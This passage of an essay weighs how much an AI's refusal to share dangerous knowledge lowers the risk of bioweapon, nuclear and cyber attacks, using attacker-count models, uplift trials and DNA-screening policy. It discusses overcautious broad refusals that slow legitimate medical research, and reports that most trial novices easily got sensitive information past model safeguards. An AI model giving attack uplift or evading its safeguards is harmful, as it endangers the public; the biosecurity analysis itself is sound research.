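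Withholding fails if any one of the four conditions fails, so moderate confidence in each gives fairly little confidence overall. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the others held, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. Even if all four held, the actor might turn to another weapon that he already understands. An AI that withholds disclosure can often recognize the danger, since people have already studied it, but its refusals soon lose their value if the same knowledge is available elsewhere. An AI that withholds discovery does not have this problem, because no other source has the knowledge yet, but it must recognize a danger that nobody has described.

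## Mass destruction by individuals and small groups: how much withholding lowers the risk

Withholding knowledge is most likely to work against Type-1 ("easy nukes") vulnerabilities. Very few people would use the means of mass destruction (Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual"), so those means have to spread widely before they reach one of them. These people also have no authority over the AI, unlike its developer or a government.

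How much withholding knowledge helps depends on how many attackers it stops, how many it would take to devastate civilization, and how long the protection has to last. This reasoning depends on missing knowledge being a large part of what holds would-be attackers back.

### Counting attackers

The expected number of attackers, $\lambda$, is the population $N$ times the share $w$ who would attack if they could, times the share $a$ who are able to:

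$$\lambda = N \times w \times a$$

Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million gives 8,200 such people in a population of 8.2 billion. Suppose 1 per cent of people could carry out an attack with an AI's help, and would-be attackers are as capable as anyone else. The expected number of attackers is then 82. If the AI refuses to help and only 0.01 per cent of people could do so without it, the expected number falls to 0.82.

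If people decide independently and the average number of attackers is $\lambda$, the chance that nobody attacks is $e^{-\lambda}$. With an average of 0.82, the chance of at least one attacker is still $1-e^{-0.82}$, or about 56 per cent. The table shows how this chance and the chance of at least 200 attackers change with the share of people who are able to attack.

| Share of people able | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 200 |
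|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 82 | almost 100% | negligible |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 99.97% | negligible |
| 0.01% | 0.82 | 56% | negligible |
| 0.001% | 0.082 | 8% | negligible |

The last two columns correspond to two of Bostrom's scenarios. In "easy nukes", one person can destroy one city, and it takes hundreds of people to devastate civilization. If the threshold is 200 cities, a gatekeeper that reduces the able share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent prevents devastation, although the destruction of 82 cities would still be the worst disaster in history. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a single release of a disease kills billions. The same tenfold cut then achieves almost nothing, and so does a second one. The risk drops substantially only when the expected number of attackers falls below one.

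For the worst technologies, then, a mediocre gatekeeper may be hardly better than none. The result also depends heavily on how many people are willing to attack, which nobody knows. If ten people per million are willing instead of one, the hundredfold cut leaves 8.2 expected attackers and near-certain disaster. If only one in ten million is willing, it leaves a risk of 8 per cent.

The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful. Bostrom expects mass destruction to tempt more people once an attack has shown that it is possible. If the first explosion in the "easy nukes" scenario made ten times as many people willing to attack, the 8.2 attackers left by a strong gatekeeper would become 82. Preventing or delaying the first attack is therefore more valuable than it appears from the simple count.

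The model also assumes that each attacker works alone, whereas in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario the attack takes five semi-skilled people working together for a year. Members of the apocalyptic residual are rare and have to find one another without alerting the police. An AI that did the work of four teammates would remove the need to recruit them, as well as supplying the missing knowledge. Refusing to apply dangerous knowledge for a user can therefore lower the risk even when the user could have looked it up.

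### An estimate for biological attacks

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organization, used a model of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) to estimate the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He divided potential attackers into about 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. He estimated that, without advanced AI help, about 20 per cent of the first group, 1 per cent of the second and 0.1 per cent of the third could make a suitable virus.

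He then supposed that an AI could coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. The shares rise to 40 per cent, 11 per cent and 1 per cent. Once he allows for people who would be caught or stopped, the number of capable people grows from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. If those yearly chances stayed the same for ten years, the risk over the decade would be 1.5 per cent without the AI's help and 10 per cent with it.

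The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to make a virus. He gets this result even though he assumes that AI would double the share of non-biologists who try. He estimates that 0.3 per million biologists would try each year, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 per million in the other two groups before AI help. These figures are much lower than Bostrom's one in a million, but they cover one kind of attack in one year. If non-biologists are indeed less inclined to try, an estimate that treats willingness and ability as unrelated will somewhat overstate how much a gatekeeper lowers the risk by keeping the general public ignorant.

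The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with AI help runs from 0.15 per cent to about 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the model. Their central estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent without AI help and 0.6 per cent with it, but they agreed with Righetti that AI help would multiply the risk several times.

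Righetti assumes that an epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, which is more than 1.2 billion. His estimate is most useful for judging how far a gatekeeper could change the number of capable people. His figures imply a roughly tenfold change, so the simple model's hundredfold cut is optimistic, at least for biology as it stands.

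When he added an AI that could help identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths rose from 14,000 a year to 50,000. An AI that published such findings could still do a great deal of harm, even if it coached nobody.

### Fewer able people or fewer willing ones

In the simple count, halving the number of willing people has the same effect as halving the number of able ones. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because people know very little about how destructive a technology will be before anyone has invented it.

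Let $R$ be the present number of potential attackers, and let $m$ be the number it would take to devastate civilization. A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if $m$ is no larger than $R$. Beyond that, $m$ might be one, or a hundred, or close to $R$ itself. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. If $m$ could lie anywhere in the $k$ orders of magnitude below $R$, then dividing the number of attackers by $c$ saves civilization only when $m$ falls between $R/c$ and $R$. The probability of that is

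$$\frac{\log_{10} c}{k}$$

For a halving, $c = 2$ and $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$, so the risk falls by $0.30/k$. The reduction is 10 per cent for three orders of magnitude ($k = 3$) and 5 per cent for six ($k = 6$), which matches Bostrom's range. In his example, a technology lets an average person kill anywhere between a million people and everyone alive. That range is just under four orders of magnitude, so the reduction is about 8 per cent.

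By the same formula, large cuts lower the risk much more. A hundredfold cut in the number of able people removes $2/k$ of the risk, which is two thirds when $k$ is three orders of magnitude and one third when it is six. A tenfold cut, closer to Righetti's figures, removes between a third and a sixth. Ability and malice have the same effect in the formula, but a tenfold or hundredfold change is much easier to imagine in knowledge than in malice. No known program of education, policing or psychiatry would reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world a hundredfold.

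At the bottom of the range, the formula slightly overstates how much the gatekeeper lowers the risk. It treats the number of attackers as fixed, so an average of 0.82 counts as fewer than one and therefore safe, when the chance of at least one attacker is 56 per cent.

Bostrom's prior may also be too pessimistic. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggest that an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If the destructiveness of new technologies followed the same pattern, most Type-1 technologies would be near the mild end of the range, where devastation takes many attackers and a gatekeeper can easily reduce their number below the threshold. The table compares the two assumptions over four orders of magnitude.

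| Cut in the number of attackers | Risk removed if every order of magnitude is equally likely | Risk removed if tenfold deadlier technologies are about three times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 30% |
| Tenfold | 25% | 69% |
| Hundredfold | 50% | 91% |

The second assumption is hard to rely on because the record covers attacks by people using existing weapons, often badly, and a black ball would by definition depart from that record. But the comparison shows that Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent comes more from his prior than from anything known about attackers. Under either assumption, a gatekeeper that achieves a large cut is worth having and does much more than one that only inconveniences half of all attackers.

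### Weak attackers and powerful ones

So far we have assumed that every attacker is equally capable, but a few are governments or rich organizations and a great many are individuals with little money or training. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked which group is more likely to carry out a biological attack. They modeled an attack as a chain of $N$ independent steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, all of which must succeed.

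The model also assumes that an actor's chance of success at each step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. It further assumes that power follows a power law, so weak actors are extremely common and very powerful ones extremely rare. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, despite the rarity of such actors. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

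An actor with a small chance of success at each step is much less likely to complete a long chain of steps than a short one. If $n$ actors each have a chance $p$ of success at each of $N$ steps, the expected number of successes is $n p^N$. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors with a 10 per cent chance at each step, and ten strong ones with a 90 per cent chance. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak actors and about 5.9 for the strong ones. With three steps, it is 10 for the weak and about 7.3 for the strong. Removing two steps therefore multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by 100, but the strong actors' by only about 1.2.

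An AI that completes a step for its user effectively removes that step, and refusing restores it. In the example, restoring two steps lowers the total from about 17 successes to 6, nearly all of them by strong actors. So withholding can stop nearly all the attackers it is aimed at and still leave about a third of the danger. A government that wants such a weapon poses a different problem, because it can employ its own scientists and may control the AI.

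Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step is the main limit on an actor. A gatekeeper should therefore guard the step that attackers find hardest. If the chance of completing a step follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, an extra unit of difficulty lowers a weak actor's chance from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, but lowers another actor's chance only from 95 per cent to about 87 per cent. Refusing help with something that attackers already do well is like the second case, so it annoys many people while stopping very few.

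Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, takes the idea of a hardest step much further. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that one late stage of developing a new biological weapon is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the stages before it, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If he is right, only well-funded groups that set out to do harm could produce a weapon with global effects. He thinks governments should stop trying to control what large numbers of ordinary biologists can do and rely instead on intelligence agencies, which could spot such a large program.

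Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says place most of the danger in the many weak actors. Their own conclusion is closer to his, since they expect a powerful perpetrator unless the chain is short. They disagree with him about whether AI and biotechnology can shorten the chain. If Montague is right, there is no biological black ball that individuals could use, and a gatekeeper would have little to protect against in that field. But his argument concerns newly designed organisms, while Bostrom's Type-1 covers anything that makes mass destruction easy, in any science.

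Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that AI companies' focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). This fits the risk-chain model well, because if a company stopped all lone attackers, the most likely remaining attacks would be those by states or terrorist groups.

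### How long the protection has to last

Counting attackers once gives a snapshot, but people keep being born, learning and becoming desperate. A risk that looks small this year accumulates for as long as the technology exists. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model around this point while trying to estimate how long civilizations on other planets might survive. It has two parameters: $E$, the number of actors able to end civilization, and $P$, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The median survival time is then roughly

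$$\frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

Sotos concluded that human civilization's median survival time might be decades to centuries. That estimate depends on values for $E$ and $P$ that nobody can measure well, so the formula is more informative than the estimate. Suppose 82 million people, 1 per cent of humanity, are able to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The median survival time is then about three days. Cutting the number of able people a hundredfold extends it to ten months. A median of a century requires no more than about 7,000 such people, fewer than one in a million.

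These figures are much worse than the 56 per cent risk in the simple count, because that count gives willing people only one chance to attack, while in this calculation the danger returns every year. Both calculations assume a technology that lets one person end civilization. Withholding knowledge of such a technology is useful mainly because it delays the disaster.

The median also makes the time available for building defenses seem longer than it is. With a median of 100 years, the accumulated risk passes 1 per cent in less than a year and a half. Sotos therefore compares the time a civilization takes to reach a 1 per cent risk with the time it needs to build defenses. A society that won't accept a risk above 1 per cent must have its defenses nearly ready when the technology arrives.

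If defenses can be built at all, even an imperfect gatekeeper may be valuable. Suppose a technology brings a steady risk of devastation of 5 per cent a year, and effective defenses take ten years. The total risk over that period is

$$1 - e^{-0.05 \times 10} \approx 39\%$$

If withholding cuts the yearly rate to 1 per cent, the total risk before the defenses arrive falls from 39 per cent to about 10 per cent. Without the defenses, the risk at the lower rate reaches the same 39 per cent after 50 years.

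Whether defenses arrive depends partly on the technology. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable, but if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on the order of inventions. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that already has immunity. But he also allows for "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. Against those, refusing to explain a known method only postpones the disaster, and the best hope is that nobody discovers the method.

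Bostrom suggests that several years might pass before an average person could master a dangerous new biological technique, and that until then only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse it. During that time, employers could noticeably reduce the risk by screening the people they hire. An AI that taught the technique to anyone would end this period early, so refusing to teach it would keep measures such as background checks working for longer.

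### What refusals cost the defense

Defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Bostrom notes that advocates of open publication argue it lets more scientists work on countermeasures. Montague thinks recent advances in biotechnology help defenders as well as attackers. A gatekeeper that refuses both groups lowers the yearly risk but delays the defenses.

In the constant-risk model, the total risk depends only on the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years. Cutting the rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent is therefore worthwhile unless it makes the defensive work take more than five times as long. The margin is much smaller if other AIs supply most of what the gatekeeper refuses. If the rate falls only to 4 per cent, extending a ten-year defensive program by two and a half years cancels the benefit.

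Broad refusals can do worse than narrow ones even when they stop more attackers. The table's figures for yearly risk and the time until defenses arrive are invented, and the totals are calculated from them.

| What the AI does | Yearly risk | Years until defenses | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 5% | 10 | 39% |
| Refuses narrowly | 2% | 12 | 21% |
| Refuses nearly all biology | 1% | 30 | 26% |

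The third row assumes that AI would have made the defensive research about three times faster. If the speed-up is smaller, broad refusal is the better choice. The choice therefore depends as much on how much AI speeds up defenders as on how much it helps attackers, but developers have published much more about the help to attackers.

Some defenses require no dangerous knowledge. Bostrom recommends outbreak monitoring, stronger public health systems and better air filtration, and an AI can help with all of these without teaching anyone how to cause an epidemic. They also work against diseases nobody has anticipated. Vaccines and drugs for a particular pathogen are harder for an AI to help with safely, because their developers have to study the pathogen itself. Refusals do the most damage to this research, and the case for giving vetted researchers access to a less restricted model is strongest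 here.

Refusals also slow medical research unrelated to weapons. Righetti's central estimate is that AI help for lone attackers would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. About 60 million people die each year, so AI-assisted research would match that figure if it prevented one death in 5,000. On his numbers alone, refusing most biology questions would cause more deaths than it prevented if it slowed medical progress even slightly. The argument for broad refusals therefore depends on the much larger disasters that Bostrom has in mind. Even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of killing 15 per cent of humanity amounts to more than 1.2 million expected deaths a year.

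## Mass destruction by individuals and small groups: is missing knowledge what stops them?

The case for withholding knowledge to prevent Type-1 vulnerabilities assumes that would-be attackers lack knowledge rather than hands-on skill, materials, money or organization. A gatekeeper has no influence over materials, and it can withhold skill only to the extent that an AI could have taught it. Its value therefore depends on which of these shortages has been stopping attackers.

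### Three cases

Very few groups have tried to cause mass destruction, so analysts rely heavily on a few cases. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with plenty of money and scientifically trained members. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries.

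Aum had also tried to make and use biological weapons, and failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines both programs. It draws on long interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to a review published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Presenting the findings, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference between the two programs by saying that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

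Aum is good evidence that *written* knowledge isn't enough, though people usually cite it as evidence about knowledge in general. The group already had the motive, money, premises and staff. Bostrom notes that both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If Aum's biologists lacked someone experienced to tell them what they were doing wrong, a patient AI coach might have provided that help. The case is therefore less reassuring about a system that can answer questions as the work goes along than about libraries and search engines.

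In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A National Academy of Sciences committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the sender had the knowledge, skill and material because of his job, and would not have needed an AI's help.

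Insiders like this seem to be rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out a biological attack seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. A gatekeeper helps keep expertise from people who have the motive, but it can't stop someone who already has both. Background checks and laboratory security are the defenses against that person.

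In the spring of 1964, the American government tested how far written knowledge could take someone toward a nuclear weapon. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists to design one from unclassified sources alone. It called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily one more country could get the bomb. After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a "credible" design. They later learned that the device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003).

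The organizers had left out engineering and manufacture, and laboratory staff supplied the results of any tests the physicists asked for. Much of the official evaluation is still secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly what "credible" meant. Even so, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop such a weapon, according to newly declassified records (National Security Archive, 2025). No private group is known to have built one in the 60 years since, most likely because a design is useless without fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium).

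### Skill that nobody has written down

Many specialists think biology has its own barrier, the need for tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using the histories of state weapons programs. The American and Soviet programs had budgets and staff that no terrorist could match, yet their scientists struggled to pass skills from one laboratory to another. Secrecy makes this harder, because hiding a project means separating people who need to learn from one another.

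Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, build on her work and distinguish three forms of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, or not where a beginner would look. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the steady hand of someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times. "Collective" knowledge belongs to a team whose members know different things and have learned to work together. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris compare biology to aircraft engineering, where the parts are standard and well understood, but that doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly an airplane.

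AI can supply some of these forms of knowledge more easily than others. A model that has read many papers, manuals and forum posts may be able to supply much weak tacit knowledge. It may also replace part of a team, since one system can answer questions from several disciplines. Somatic knowledge is the hardest for it to supply, because the user has to learn it through physical practice.

How much the need for hands-on skill matters depends on how long the skill takes to learn. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera emphasizes that even simple tasks are demanding, and writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can reliably measure out a small volume of liquid. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.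 They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a complete procedure and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

Both sides cite iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer living cells. Jia and colleagues note that some 7,500 students take part each year, including high-schoolers. Jefferson and colleagues note that senior scientists guide the teams closely, and that one student gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. These observations are compatible, because beginners can learn quickly if they have a mentor. The disagreement is about whether an AI can be that mentor.

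Olvera also finds it reassuring that an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. In her example, a plan has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the whole plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time (Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*). If an AI raised the chance to 80 per cent on three of the steps, the plan would still succeed only about 3 per cent of the time, which supports her view that helping with a few steps isn't enough.

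But the calculation assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. Someone who notices a failure can usually start that step again. With three independent tries, the chance of getting through a step rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39 per cent. The tries wouldn't be independent, though, because a beginner who doesn't understand a mistake is likely to repeat it. An AI's explanation of what went wrong would therefore be especially useful to an attacker, and it is the kind of help a gatekeeper has most reason to withhold.

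### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can be a mentor comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all access to a well-equipped laboratory and the internet. About half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless.

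The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far.

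Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the help may have been worth nothing, but it probably didn't triple anyone's chances. If AI multiplies the number of capable people by 1.4, refusing to help removes a little under a third of them. That is much less than the tenfold cut that Luca Righetti's estimates implied in the attacker-count model, though he was imagining an AI that coaches people well. (Righetti was also one of the trial's senior authors.)

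So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Forecasters also overestimated how many novices would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, conducted before the results came out, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents expected 12 per cent to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it.

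Some of the trial's conditions were easier than a real attacker's, and others were harder. Participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to find materials, which would be a serious obstacle for a criminal. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, and weren't allowed to study at home. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five people have a year.

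One result counts against a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA, which involves a lot of computer analysis, was much harder.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to find out why the DNA task had gone so badly. According to the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 of them had succeeded, so it looked as though most knew what to do but couldn't do it.

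Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their final attempts, they found that 27 members of the AI group had used the wrong pieces and four more the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did. That is a success rate of about 41 per cent for the hands-on part, almost twice what the original figures suggested. It may be too high, because some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

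The problem was often a bad plan, which the AI had frequently supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The trial's low success rate was therefore partly due to the weaknesses of mid-2025 models, and a gatekeeper can't rely on it to last.

A trial of work done entirely on computers gave a very different result from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who worked without it.

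The size of the effect is uncertain because ten of the participants did most of the written questions, a few people found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. A fourfold gain in correct answers also doesn't mean that people would produce four times as many working viruses.

The most worrying figure for a gatekeeper is that nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This shows that a company can train a model to refuse and still have it answer most of what a curious beginner asks. The result may not apply to current refusals, because participants used models from the first half of 2025, well before Anthropic introduced the much broader filters of Claude Fable 5.

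AI models had already done well on questions about laboratory problems before either trial. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 has 322 questions about why an experiment failed and what to do next. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one, which partly explains why leading virologists averaged 22 per cent. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices in the computer trial scored 28 per cent on the test with AI help. Recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

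The novices used older models, so part of that gap reflects progress in the models. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. People who don't know the subject tend to ask poor questions and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. This gives some protection, but it will weaken as people get used to AI and models need less direction.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, which are mostly of historical interest. In 2024, RAND had 15 small teams plan attacks on paper and found no significant difference between teams with AI and teams with only the internet. An OpenAI study of 100 people the same year found small gains that could have been due to chance. Two laboratory pilots in 2025, with eight and ten people, were too small to be conclusive. By then,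 Claude Opus 4 had multiplied participants' scores by about 2.5 in Anthropic's trials of written plans.

### Are newer models better coaches?

Every published controlled laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Evidence about current models is mixed and comes mostly from tests of the models themselves.

According to the same Hindustan Times article, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons. This is a cautious standard. It means that a company's tests failed to show safety, and the public can't infer from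 it how many people could now develop such weapons.

Choosing the next experiment is still difficult for AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a certain point and asked what experiment should come next. They graded each answer on 20 or more criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. Both were good at interpreting earlier experiments. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the knowledge it needed but had failed to apply it.

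Only an expert can give that hint, so for now AI may add more to the abilities of trained biologists than to those of the general public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that do some biological design work by themselves, which lets more people use specialist tools and lets experts test far more designs. Experts are the hardest users for a gatekeeper to screen, because their dangerous requests look like their ordinary work.

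Developers are still not testing this very thoroughly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a few novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared help from Beam with help from Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. It involved no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that it was too small for statistical significance and covered only one pathogen. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

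Comparing a new model with a rival's is a sensible way to judge whether releasing it adds to the danger. But if every developer uses this test, each model can be slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last and still pass. Comparing each model with the internet alone, as the 2026 trials did, would reveal the accumulated increase.

It is well established that AI helps a lot with planning and analysis. Its help with hands-on lab work was small in mid-2025 and is probably bigger now. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reaches a similar view of the existing trials. Nobody has yet repeated the Active Site trial with current models. Developers would probably learn more about how strict their biology filters need to be from repeating it than from any other single experiment.

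### Nuclear, biological and cyber weapons compared

How much a refusal protects depends on what is left for an attacker to do once he has the information.

| Field | Main barrier once the attacker has the written knowledge | What withholding can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, which takes a large industrial effort to make | Little, unless the AI finds an easier way to make the material |
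| Chemical | Trained staff, ingredients and a means of spreading the agent | Something, though attacks have killed far too few people to threaten civilization |
| Biological | Laboratory skill, equipment and starting material | Disputed: it depends on how well an AI can coach |
| Cyber | Very little beyond a computer and time | A lot against each attacker, but only until another AI finds the same flaw |

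The basic knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb has been available for decades, so a model that refuses to explain bomb physics adds very little protection. An AI could still do harm by discovering a cheap way to produce fissile material or to do without it. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is a world in which that material barrier turned out not to exist. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that withholding known information has limits, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of withholding new discoveries.

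Cyberattacks are at the other extreme, because software needs no laboratory and an AI agent can carry out an attack as well as explain it. Sometimes a system is safe only because attackers don't know about a flaw in it, so an AI's refusal to help may be enough to prevent an attack. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks, but much of that rise involved familiar methods that needed no secret knowledge.

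Cyberattacks have also done far less damage than Bostrom's definition of devastation requires. The most expensive on record is probably NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and was attributed by Western governments to the Russian military. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. World output is now above $100 trillion a year, so halving it for a decade would take more than 5,000 attacks of that size every year. Damage might not simply add up, since simultaneous attacks on electricity, payments and water could do much more harm than separate ones. Still, someone who thinks cyberweapons are a Type-1 vulnerability has to explain how the damage would become thousands of times worse and stay that way for ten years.

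Biology is the field where withholding knowledge is most likely to matter for civilization as a whole. A disease could do enough harm to reach Bostrom's threshold because it spreads without further help from the attacker, and making one might not require rare materials, as a nuclear bomb does. Knowledge, including the kind gained through coaching, is plausibly a large part of what novices lack, though the trials haven't established how large.

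### Checking DNA orders

Screening DNA orders is another checkpoint, and it can stop an attacker who already has the knowledge he needs. Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that make it to their specifications. Gammack, who runs one of these companies, explains how screening works in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it looks into who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it.

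Screening DNA orders works equally well whether the attacker learned what to order from a closed AI, a downloaded one or a university course. It can also catch a trained biologist, who would barely be slowed down by an AI's refusal. An order includes a real name and a delivery address, so a suspicious one can lead the police to someone before he has made anything. An AI company, by contrast, may not know who its user is, and a refused user can try another model without anyone noticing. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) calls DNA suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

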